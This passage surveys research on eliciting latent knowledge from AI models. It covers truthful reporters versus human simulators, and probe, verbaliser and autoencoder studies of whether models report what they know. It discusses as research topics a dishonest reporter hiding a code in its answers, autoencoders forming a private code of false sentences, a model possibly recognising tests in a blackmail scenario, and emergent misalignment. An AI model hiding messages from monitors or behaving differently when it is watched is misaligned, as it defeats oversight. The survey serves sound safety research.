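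Their main example concerns three insurance plans. Insurers approve 90% of claims under plans 1 and 3, but only 10% under plan 2. An analyst records only whether a plan is cheap (plans 1 and 2) or expensive (plan 3). The chance of approval if we put someone on a cheap plan then has no single value, because it is 90% under plan 1 and 10% under plan 2.

Xia and Bareinboim's solution is to treat "put someone on a cheap plan" as a random choice between the two cheap plans. There are two companies, and both sell cheap plans to half their customers. At the first company, 80% of those customers get plan 1, and at the second only 20% do. The chances of approval on a cheap plan are then

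$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1=0.26.$$

The information that the map discards becomes extra noise in the simple model. The simple model also gains a causal link that the detailed one lacks. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only by influencing which plan the customer gets. In the simple model, it affects approval even among people with cheap plans, because "cheap" doesn't identify the specific plan.

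If we treat the seal in the same way, the owner's equation becomes a 75% probability that removing the diamond breaks the seal. A simulator that used this better model would be calibrated. On each of the 925 nights with an intact seal, it would assign a probability of $900/925$, or about 97%, that the diamond is safe. However, it still couldn't identify the 25 of those nights with a theft, because even with a corrected model the owner lacks evidence that translation can supply.

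The corrected probability also depends on how thieves usually behave. Xia and Bareinboim note that an abstract intervention can correspond to many different mixtures of detailed ones, so someone has to choose the mixture. The 75% would be badly wrong for a thief who knew about the seal and always went through the bottom, or for an AI that searches for plans that look good to the owner. Asking the reporter directly about the outcome we care about is safer than asking about a broad category and working out the consequences ourselves.

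Christiano's post describes the same loss of information with a medical example. The AI models bacteria and the human doesn't, so the map discards everything about which bacteria live where. In the human's model, Alice is "sick", and sickness is unpredictable. If the human has no concept of sickness, their model treats Alice's cough as noise.

### Should the reporter say "miasma"?

Unlike the variables discussed so far, some of the human's variables may not refer to anything. Christiano and colleagues consider people who believe that flu comes from miasma, a kind of bad air, while their AI attributes it to viruses. Suppose ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only explanation these people have for such a cluster. This raises the question of whether there was miasma at the party.

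Christiano and colleagues think the AI should answer yes. Something real causes these clusters, and people can make confident judgements about miasma when they see a cluster, so we should take "miasma" to refer to that real cause. If a bioterrorist found the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, people would see the same cluster and blame miasma again, but this time the AI should answer no, because the poisoner reproduced the usual pattern by coincidence.

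We can compare this rule with the simulator and with a literal translator, which looks for bad air and finds none:

| Cause of the illness | Simulator | Literal translator | Translator using the usual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virus | miasma | no miasma | miasma |
| A poisoner | miasma | no miasma | no miasma |

Only the last map distinguishes the two parties, and people with no concept of a virus would still want to know whether they were dealing with an ordinary outbreak or a murderer. This is a good argument for the rule. The literal translator is right about the air but gives them no information about why their friends are ill.

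The answer "miasma" can still mislead them. Suppose they believe that guests can protect themselves by leaving the house or by burning incense. If the virus spreads from guest to guest, leaving early helps but incense does nothing, so under this rule only their belief about leaving holds. Reinterpreting "miasma" wouldn't fix this, because incense doesn't protect the guests whatever the word refers to.

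The rule also requires a single usual cause. Suppose viruses caused 60% of the clusters that people have blamed on miasma and spoiled oysters caused the other 40%. "Miasma" could then refer to both causes or only to viruses, and people's use of the word doesn't seem to settle which. Christiano and colleagues accept that the boundaries are fuzzy. They would never accept miasma as a convincing counterexample to a training method, because the human model isn't rich enough to make unambiguous claims about miasma. They regard the right behaviour in this case as a question for philosophy rather than machine learning.

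Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* allows for a different answer, that some latent variables correspond to nothing. A map could then leave "miasma" undefined and report only on the guests' health. This avoids endorsing a false theory, and it seems right for ghosts, since people's judgements about them have no regular cause. With miasma, though, the map would lose the distinction between an outbreak and a poisoning.

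Christiano suggests giving up on a strict map in such cases. Suppose Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that won't make her ill, and someone asks whether she is sick. The AI could explain that the case is unusual instead of answering yes or no, even if it can't convey its whole model. Christiano doesn't think safety requires this, but it seems to him like the right behaviour, so he hesitates to train the map at all.

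### Asking only unambiguous questions

Christiano and colleagues mostly avoid these puzzles by asking only for unambiguous answers, which they call "narrow" elicitation. The questions must already mean something to the human. The AI doesn't have to explain new concepts, and it may describe events beyond human understanding as chance.

Their examples show how much this still includes. If an AI models a chair as constantly changing physical fields and a person asks whether it is the same chair as a minute ago, the AI should say yes, because people use "the same chair" to explain why it looks the same. If someone has replaced the chair with an identical one, the AI would be wrong to say nothing happened to it. If they replaced it one tiny piece at a time, we might argue about whether it is the same chair, but "nothing happened to it" is still clearly wrong. So it is often more useful to ask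 why something looks as it does than which category it belongs to.

The same approach works for a strawberry that an AI has built from scratch. We may be unsure whether it counts as a strawberry, but we can more easily tell whether it grew on a plant. If the plant is in doubt too, we can ask where its seed came from, and keep going back until we reach a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

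What counts as chance depends on the human's model. If Alice asks Bob for a random number and tiny machines in his brain make him say "7", Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation. If she asks for the capital of France and the machines make him say "Paris", it is wrong to say he gave that answer because he learned it in school. People have a model of how Bob remembers facts, and the machines have replaced the process that model describes.

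*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests that narrow answers may be enough to use powerful AI safely. If AI keeps people safe while they grow wiser, they can decide the hard questions later. If it ever becomes ambiguous whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so the AI never needs to handle the borderline cases correctly.

A plan might do harm entirely through things people have no words for. Christiano's post imagines tiny machines that nudge apparently random events in people's brains so that those people eventually choose to make more paperclips. He tentatively thinks this isn't a problem of mismatched concepts. He argues that an AI that caused or could prevent this harm must understand that the events are biased towards paperclips, and that this fact can be put in human terms without describing the machines. The argument depends on being able to elicit the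 AI's reasoning about long-term effects, which he acknowledges may pose serious problems of its own.

In their later report, Christiano and colleagues do not expect narrow elicitation to detect subtle manipulation, so they would handle it separately. Suppose a brilliant marketer picks a ten-second advert that will lead a viewer to devote their life to paperclips five years later. The viewer can't see anything wrong with the advert. But beforehand they would have been equally happy to watch many others, and after almost any of those they would dislike the idea of devoting their life to paperclips. The AI could therefore treat the outcome as bad without anyone understanding how the advert worked. Christiano and colleagues call this approach their best guess and say it needs much more work, partly because it relies on predictions about what would have happened otherwise.

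Restricting the problem to unambiguous questions also leaves open how to recognise them. People who believed in miasma may have thought questions about it were as straightforward as questions about diamonds. A question counts as unambiguous if someone with full understanding would find it so, and the human lacks that understanding. Researchers can apply this standard to an invented example because they know everything about it, but a training method would have to apply it to real cases.

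### Would a guaranteed method prove too much?

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to ARC's request for feedback, argues that a reliable method for finding a translator would have implausible consequences. It considers a question with yes-or-no answers, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and an "easy set" of cases that humans always answer correctly and can recognise as easy. The hypothetical method takes a predictor and labels from the easy set, and returns a reporter with two guarantees:

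- It is conservative, so it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no". It may wrongly answer "no".
- It is helpful, so it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

The method only has to work if the predictor computes something useful, meaning that some simple function of its intermediate values would satisfy both guarantees.

We then apply the method repeatedly. Every "yes" from the first reporter is correct, so we can add those cases to the easy set as training data, train another predictor, and apply the method again to get at least one more correct "yes". We keep all the reporters and answer "yes" whenever any of them does. If we can always find a useful predictor while there are cases left to learn, the process stops only when the combined reporter answers everything correctly. It must eventually stop if the number of cases is finite, although it might take an enormous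 number of rounds. With infinitely many cases, it could add new ones forever and still miss some, and the write-up doesn't prove that it would converge.

The consequence seems too strong because people extend their concepts according to what they want. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, then had to classify a very experienced pilot from abroad who had no local licence. Several answers fitted the facts, and the organisers chose one that suited their purposes. A reporter that was right about every such case would have to know people's values, but its training data contained only answers to factual questions, so it is unclear where it would have learned them. The write-up doesn't find a formal contradiction, but it treats this problem as a sign that no such method exists.

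Commenters raised what seems to be the most serious problem with the argument, which is that the set of cases changes partway through. At first it contains only cases with a clear answer, but the conclusion is surprising only if the set also includes cases where the meaning of "vault" or "diamond" depends on human purposes. If we include those cases, the assumption that we can always find a useful predictor is already doubtful. Otherwise, the reporter only has to answer every clear factual question correctly, which is what ARC was hoping for.

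Another commenter pointed out that the reporter could answer "ambiguous". A planner that requires a clear "yes" can then choose plans that keep the diamond plainly safe, and nobody has to decide whether a diamond that has been taken apart and rebuilt is still the same one.

The write-up replies that a reporter needs to understand our values even to know when to stop. One of its defenders imagined surgery that turns a dog's body into its mirror image. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because its body can no longer use any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond does no harm its owner would care about, and neither does moving or rotating the dog. It is hard to see how a reporter could know that mirroring matters for the dog and not for the diamond without knowing what we want from each. The commenter who had asked when to stop agreed that cases like the dog are unclear, but still expected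 a safe set of extensions to exist, starting with direct logical consequences of the easy cases.

Another objection reaches a similar conclusion without the repeated steps. Suppose two owners give identical labels on every easy case but disagree about whether a rebuilt diamond is the original. A method that sees only the labels and the predictor has to return the same reporter for both. If that reporter is conservative for both owners, it must answer "no" about the rebuilt diamond, which is wrong for the owner who considers it the original.

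This still allows the reporter to say "yes" wherever the two owners agree, such as when a complicated defence leaves the diamond untouched. But we can imagine a third owner who counts the diamond as safe only if the plan also has fewer than fifty steps. If every easy case has a short plan, this owner labels those cases the same way, and a conservative reporter has to answer "no" about every longer plan. By inventing more owners, we could force a "no" in every case outside the easy set. A method with both guarantees therefore needs an assumption that excludes such strange concepts. Requiring the concept to be a simple function of the predictor's calculations might exclude many of them, but several concepts could meet that requirement, including the owner's own opinion of whether the diamond is safe.

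## Evidence from trained language models

An experiment can show which map training produces only if it includes questions that the human gets wrong but the experimenter can check. Such questions are rare, and most datasets of true and false statements cover facts that people know. On those facts the translator and the simulator give the same answers, so either could score perfectly. Researchers therefore replace the human with a stand-in, such as a character with false beliefs or a weaker model, and test whether a method's answers match the truth or those of the stand-in.

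*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* argues that the gap between the two maps is more than theoretical, citing recent evidence that models can estimate whether their own answers are right and that a model's internal states can reveal whether a statement is true even when the text is misleading. These findings show that models contain information they don't always express, but not what a reporter would learn to say about questions that people get wrong.

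### Models that make Bob's mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions. Each of the 96 fine-tuned models answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and follows a mistaken rule if it contains the name Bob. For addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 23 + 14 = 37 and accepts 23 + 14 = 47.

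Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on Alice's prompts only, where the model's answer and the truth coincide. Probes are small classifiers that take a network's activations as input. They tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where a probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would repeat Bob's mistakes. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the untruthful and truthful contexts.

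The best probe, trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, had an AUROC of 0.79. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Probes trained to follow Bob scored 0.53, and probes trained on true labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the best probe recovered 75% of the gap between them.

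The best probe recovered 81% of the gap for addition, where Bob raises the first digit of the sum, so a model has to work out the right answer to reproduce his mistake. It recovered 86% when the question was whether one sentence implies another. There Bob only checks for words such as "not", which doesn't require the right answer, so the need to compute that answer doesn't explain the probe's success.

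The probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers they sometimes followed the model's output, which gives some support for penalising a reporter for reading variables late in the computation.

This design separates the truth from Bob's opinion but not from the opinion of a well-informed person, because the "hard" questions involve larger numbers or more obscure cities, and people still know the answers. Mallen and colleagues accept this limit. If they used questions that experts can't answer, they would have no known answers to check the probes against.

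They also tried two unsupervised probing methods, which need no labels. One looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one, with neither close to a half. These probes rarely followed the model's output, but they recovered only 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions. When they trained the probes on all the questions, as the methods' designers intended, instead of just Alice's easy ones, one method recovered 15% and the other 36%.

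Negating a statement also reverses whether someone agrees with it. If a passage describes what a character thinks, the character agrees with one statement in each pair and disagrees with the other, so the character's agreement satisfies the same conditions as the truth. In other experiments, unsupervised probes have picked up a character's opinion in this way. The vault owner's opinion would satisfy the conditions too.

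Benchmarks for measurement tampering more closely resemble the SmartVault. Mallen and colleagues describe one from 2023 whose designers trained models to predict several proxies for an outcome, much as the SmartVault's predictor forecasts camera footage. The designers then trained probes and other methods on cases where the proxies were accurate, and tested whether these methods could still predict the outcome in other cases. This test distinguishes the two maps if the human sees only the proxies. However, the designers didn't first teach their models the true outcome, so a method could fail because the model never learned it.

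### Students of weaker supervisors

In another 2023 experiment, Burns and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from a weak model. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, the stronger models corrected some of the weak model's mistakes without direct access to the true answers. They did better after extra unsupervised training related to the task, which suggests that a model recovers the truth more easily if the truth is already prominent in its activations.

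The design can distinguish the two maps because a student that simulates its teacher repeats the teacher's mistakes, while a student that translates corrects them. The students repeated some mistakes and corrected others. This is compatible with Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes, because the theorem applies to agents that earn the highest possible reward, and a student that corrects its teacher on questions like those in training earns less than that.

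A small model may also be a poor substitute for a person. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it has had far more practice predicting people's mistakes than a small model's. If so, simulation is harder in the experiment than it would be with human labels.

Later work has focused on the errors that remain. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students trained on weak supervisors' labels still perform worse than models trained on true labels, and that confidently wrong labels can destabilise a student when the test questions differ from the training questions. It addresses this by learning from internal activations which weak labels to trust. To the extent that this works, it already elicits some latent knowledge, because the activations must contain information about which labels are right.

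*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers teachers and data with systematic biases, which most earlier work assumed were absent. It proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident, which helps if the student is more confident when it is right. But a student that simulates people well would also be very confident about a mistake that almost everyone makes.

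*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* uses political writing, as well as one-digit sums, to test whether a model can extrapolate to a better judge than any it trained with. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted articles, each with a label describing the slant, and then asked for "UNBIASED", a label that never appeared in training. An automated grader rated 64.8% of the responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the label recovered a little under half of the drop caused by the slanted articles. The original model had presumably already learned what unbiased writing looks like, so the label may simply have retrieved that knowledge, and such retrieval can't be relied on for questions that no human has answered correctly.

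### Characters, personas and the truth

The reporter we considered earlier looks up the predicted owner's beliefs inside the predictor, and some language models do contain such beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B short stories in which something changes and the main character either notices or doesn't. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. The researchers paired each story with a statement about what changed, in this case the milk, and trained probes on two sets of labels, one for what the character believes and one for what is true.

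Many of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, predicted the facts accurately. Most did no better than a baseline on Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Changing the activations along the direction for "Noor believes it, but it is false" raised the model's accuracy on false-belief stories from 33% to 66% and lowered it on true-belief stories from 95% to 85%. Changing them along a random direction left accuracy on false-belief stories at 33%. The model therefore seems to use this information as well as contain it.

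This is one of the few designs that cleanly separate truth from belief, because the stories include all four combinations of the two. However, the labels determined which one each probe learned. A builder who can't label hidden thefts is like someone who has only the stories where Noor sees the swap. On those stories the two sets of labels are identical, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether a probe trained only on them would learn truth or belief. It is mildly encouraging that more heads encode the facts than the beliefs.

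Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, varied the beliefs of a character that the model plays. They chose fifteen personas (ten historical figures and five generic types from past eras). For each, they wrote false statements that the persona would have accepted and others on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Both kinds of statement are false today, so a difference in how a probe scores them reflects the persona.

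The probes learned from 800 true and 800 false statements unrelated to any persona. Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, then measured how far training a model to adopt a persona moved the false statements towards 1. They also challenged the model on false claims and asked questions whose answers depended on them. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

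| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training from a written constitution | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also makes it behave badly in general. The rise in that row is in false claims about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, so it is only loosely comparable with the other rows.

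In the first row, training on in-character answers made the model identify as its persona in 98% of checks, yet the probe still classified most of the persona's false beliefs as false. This is encouraging for probes, because one that had learned to predict what the model would say should have classified those beliefs as true. But the persona still had some effect on the probe's scores. With prompting or this kind of fine-tuning, false statements that the persona would accept lost less of their score than matched false statements it would reject, for all fifteen personas.

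The last row is harder to interpret. Training may have changed what the model represents as true, or it may have changed something slightly different that the probe measures. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might track how coherent or likely a statement is. Emergent misalignment also rotated the direction that best separates true from false statements so much that they trained new probes for the altered models. The old probes, however, showed rises at least as large.

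The study separates the truth from Darwin's opinion, but not from the opinion of an educated person today, because the probes learned from statements people can check and the modern consensus on the aether is correct. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the related problem that the labels used to train such probes reflect human knowledge, which may differ from the model's. We can look up whether Bissau is in Congo, but that doesn't tell us how the model classifies the claim. If a probe disagrees with the label, either the probe has failed or the model is mistaken, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

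*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) is more optimistic, reporting that probes generalise reasonably well with limited supervision and presenting them as a promising way to elicit latent knowledge. This generalisation is evidence that the probes found something broader than the topics they were trained on. But a translator and a simulator of informed people would both generalise from one set of known facts to another, so it isn't evidence about which one a probe resembles.

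### Putting activations into words

Since about 2024, researchers have also trained language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them, or answer questions about them, in English. These verbalisers resemble ARC's reporter more closely than probes do, since a probe answers only one fixed question. They also raise the reporter's problem in a new form, because a verbaliser might work out from the activations what text the other model was processing and then answer from its own knowledge.

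A verbaliser would be a kind of simulator if it recovered the observations from the activations and then reasoned about them in a different world model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* On standard benchmark questions, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text, a verbaliser trained from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%, and so did the same base model when it received only the text and the question. The researchers then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answering from the reconstruction worked about as well as the verbaliser on most tasks. Scores on these benchmarks therefore don't show whether the verbaliser reported faithfully or inferred its answer from context.

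To separate them, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, so that only the target had this information. After checking that it had learned the attributes, they tested whether verbalisers could report them from its activations. Both verbalisation methods scored zero on all six attributes, including country and favourite food. In a milder version, they used real attributes but shuffled them so that they no longer fitted the stereotypes associated with the names. The verbaliser's answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned.

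The opposite test used a verbaliser that had learned about the invented people and a target that hadn't. A faithful verbaliser would have had nothing to report, but the trained verbaliser gave the "right" attribute 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had ten or fewer possible answers, so guessing explains the bottom of that range but probably not all of the top.

This is the best control in any study of verbalisers, because the verbaliser's own knowledge takes the place of the human model and the experimenters know exactly where it differs from the target's. The results still don't prove that the target's activations contained the information to be reported. In a related test, a linear probe trained directly on those activations scored only 18% to 38%, about as well as the verbalisers. The models also had only about 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues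 leave open whether larger ones would be more faithful.

Activation oracles are a well-known family of verbalisers. *Activation Oracles* (2025) includes an informal check in which Qwen3-8B described the film *Her* and got three of fourteen details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as low-confidence, and two of them were wrong. Asking the model ordinary follow-up questions worked about as well, so the researchers didn't pursue the approach. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) describe hallucination and vagueness as persistent problems, and note that oracles are hard to evaluate because they may be recovering the input text. They changed the training in four ways and released a new set of tests. The oracles became more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

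The secret-word task avoids the problem of recovered text. Researchers fine-tune a word into a model that never outputs it, and the oracle has to name the word from the activations. A correct answer is therefore evidence that the oracle found something inside the model. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) uses this task to test how much to trust four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. If an auditor can list the possible words, the best method is to have the oracle score each of them. Otherwise, the best-calibrated measure was how often twenty sampled answers agreed, which needed only five labelled words for tuning. Agreement between samples wouldn't help against an oracle that simulates human inference, because it would repeat the same human mistake in every sample.

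### Descriptions trained by reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained verbalisers for three of Anthropic's Claude models without any labels for what the activations mean. One model turns an activation $h$ into a paragraph of text $z$, and a second model, $AR$, reconstructs the activation from $z$ alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model when the reconstruction is close to the original. The loss is the average of $\lVert h-AR(z)\rVert^2$.

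Before this stage, both models learn from summaries that another Claude model wrote of the text the target was reading. The verbaliser therefore starts out imitating what an outside reader would say about the text, which is close to simulation. Training on reconstruction then has to move its descriptions towards what the activation contains. The share of the activations' variation that the reconstructions capture rises from about 0.3 or 0.4 after training on the summaries to between 0.6 and 0.8.

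The explanations also contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat through training. For example, the verbaliser named a source that a passage about Korean historical records doesn't mention. Claims are right more often when they concern general themes rather than details, and when they recur at neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on these patterns when they read explanations, but they measured them only for claims about the text. There is no such check on claims about what the model is thinking.

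Their best evidence of translation comes from a bug in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, often before anything in the prompt would have suggested it to a reader. The explanations led the researchers to suspect that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers were left in another language, and they later found such data. The verbaliser had therefore reported something that a reader couldn't have inferred from the prompt. This is only one case, and the researchers investigated it because it was strange.

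Their evidence that the model secretly recognises tests is weaker. In a scenario where a model could blackmail an engineer, Claude Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning a test, while the explanations described the scenario as constructed. The researchers can't observe what the model believes, so they checked whether the explanations changed as expected. The explanations mentioned evaluation more often on tests than in real use, where they did so in only 2 of 50 coding sessions. They also mentioned it less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. But a perceptive reader guessing from the transcripts would produce the same pattern, since the text itself shows that a scenario is contrived. In a third check, the researchers steered the model's internal state towards or away from awareness of being tested, and the explanations again changed as predicted. This check is more informative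 because it doesn't start from a change in the text.

The researchers also edited explanations to change the model's behaviour. In one experiment, the system prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation, rebuilt the activation, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change of state. This shows that the text-to-activation half can change the model's state in a meaningful way, but it is only indirect evidence that the activation-to-text half had described the original state correctly.

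Other researchers have questioned whether reconstruction rewards true descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* started some verbalisers from deliberately bad guesses, such as describing a baking recipe as a text about dogs. After training, they reconstructed activations nearly as well as verbalisers that started from sensible guesses, although 99.3% of their statements were still implausible. For verbalisers with a sensible start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6%. The two models can apparently develop a private code in which false sentences identify the activation, much as a dishonest reporter could hide a code in its answers to questions the human can't settle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations and translating them into French, and found only small losses. That test would miss a code made of false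 but ordinary statements, because paraphrase and translation preserve their meaning.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that nobody has validated using a language model to judge plausibility in this experiment, but it agrees with the general conclusion. It also cites a similar, independently developed system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations, so a description can identify an activation without conveying what it represents. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) tests a reward based on a distribution of activations instead of a single target, which is meant to encourage descriptions to include information that the usual reward misses.

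For the vault, a description would have to be true in the owner's language, not just identify the predictor's state. The reconstruction loss doesn't measure whether it is true in that language.

### Coherent answers and disconnected actions

If we can't see what a model believes, we can still test whether it answers as if it had beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings. The models decided whether to test patients for kidney disease, judged who was the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicted the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, some for a decision, and some for a bet at stated odds.

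Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all the answers about a case with a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{yes}\mid z)=\alpha+\beta\,\operatorname{logit}(z),$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the question. They estimate $z$ from some of the answers and use it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. For the best models, predictions stayed accurate even on a setting and a style of question that the fit hadn't included.

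A system that gave a human doctor's opinion every time, including the doctor's mistakes, would be just as coherent, and $z$ would then measure the doctor's belief. The design therefore can't distinguish translation from simulation, a weakness it shares with the consistency checks that ARC considered. Smolin and Wilder checked whether the answers contain information about the true outcome beyond what $z$ captures, and usually found little for capable models. This check would expose a model whose bets contained more information than its stated probabilities, but it can't detect knowledge that doesn't affect any of the answers.

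Their data could support a sharper test, because the outcomes for both the patients and the experiments are known and people often misjudge them. If researchers also collected human predictions for the same cases, they could check whether $z$ matches the outcome or the human prediction where the two differ.

A model may also hold accurate beliefs without acting on them. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b in a small grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and they also questioned the model directly about the grid. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and walked into the wall anyway.

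Okcu and colleagues measured the belief-action gap over 3,194 decisions, using the model's moves to infer how much it valued each position. The gap is the value the model gives up by making its actual move instead of the best move for the position the probes decode. It fell from 0.467 when they forced an immediate answer to 0.268 after the model had reasoned, even though the decoded position became less precise. They conclude that reasoning can make actions fit beliefs better without making the beliefs more precise.

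The size of the improvement is uncertain because the gap depends on the inferred values. The value model correctly predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four directions, and 45.2% afterwards. Some of the gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of the language model's values, and some of the improvement from a better estimate afterwards.

The prompt shows the whole grid, so a human reading it would know where the agent was, and a translator and a simulator would give the same report. The study instead bears on whether a variable that can be decoded also affects the model's output. Inserting reasoning from another decision made the forced action follow the inserted text, but editing the activations that the probes could decode gave only limited control over the action. Likewise, a variable that predicts the diamond's position may play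 little part in the predictor's forecast, so a builder who finds one still has to edit it and see whether the predicted video changes.
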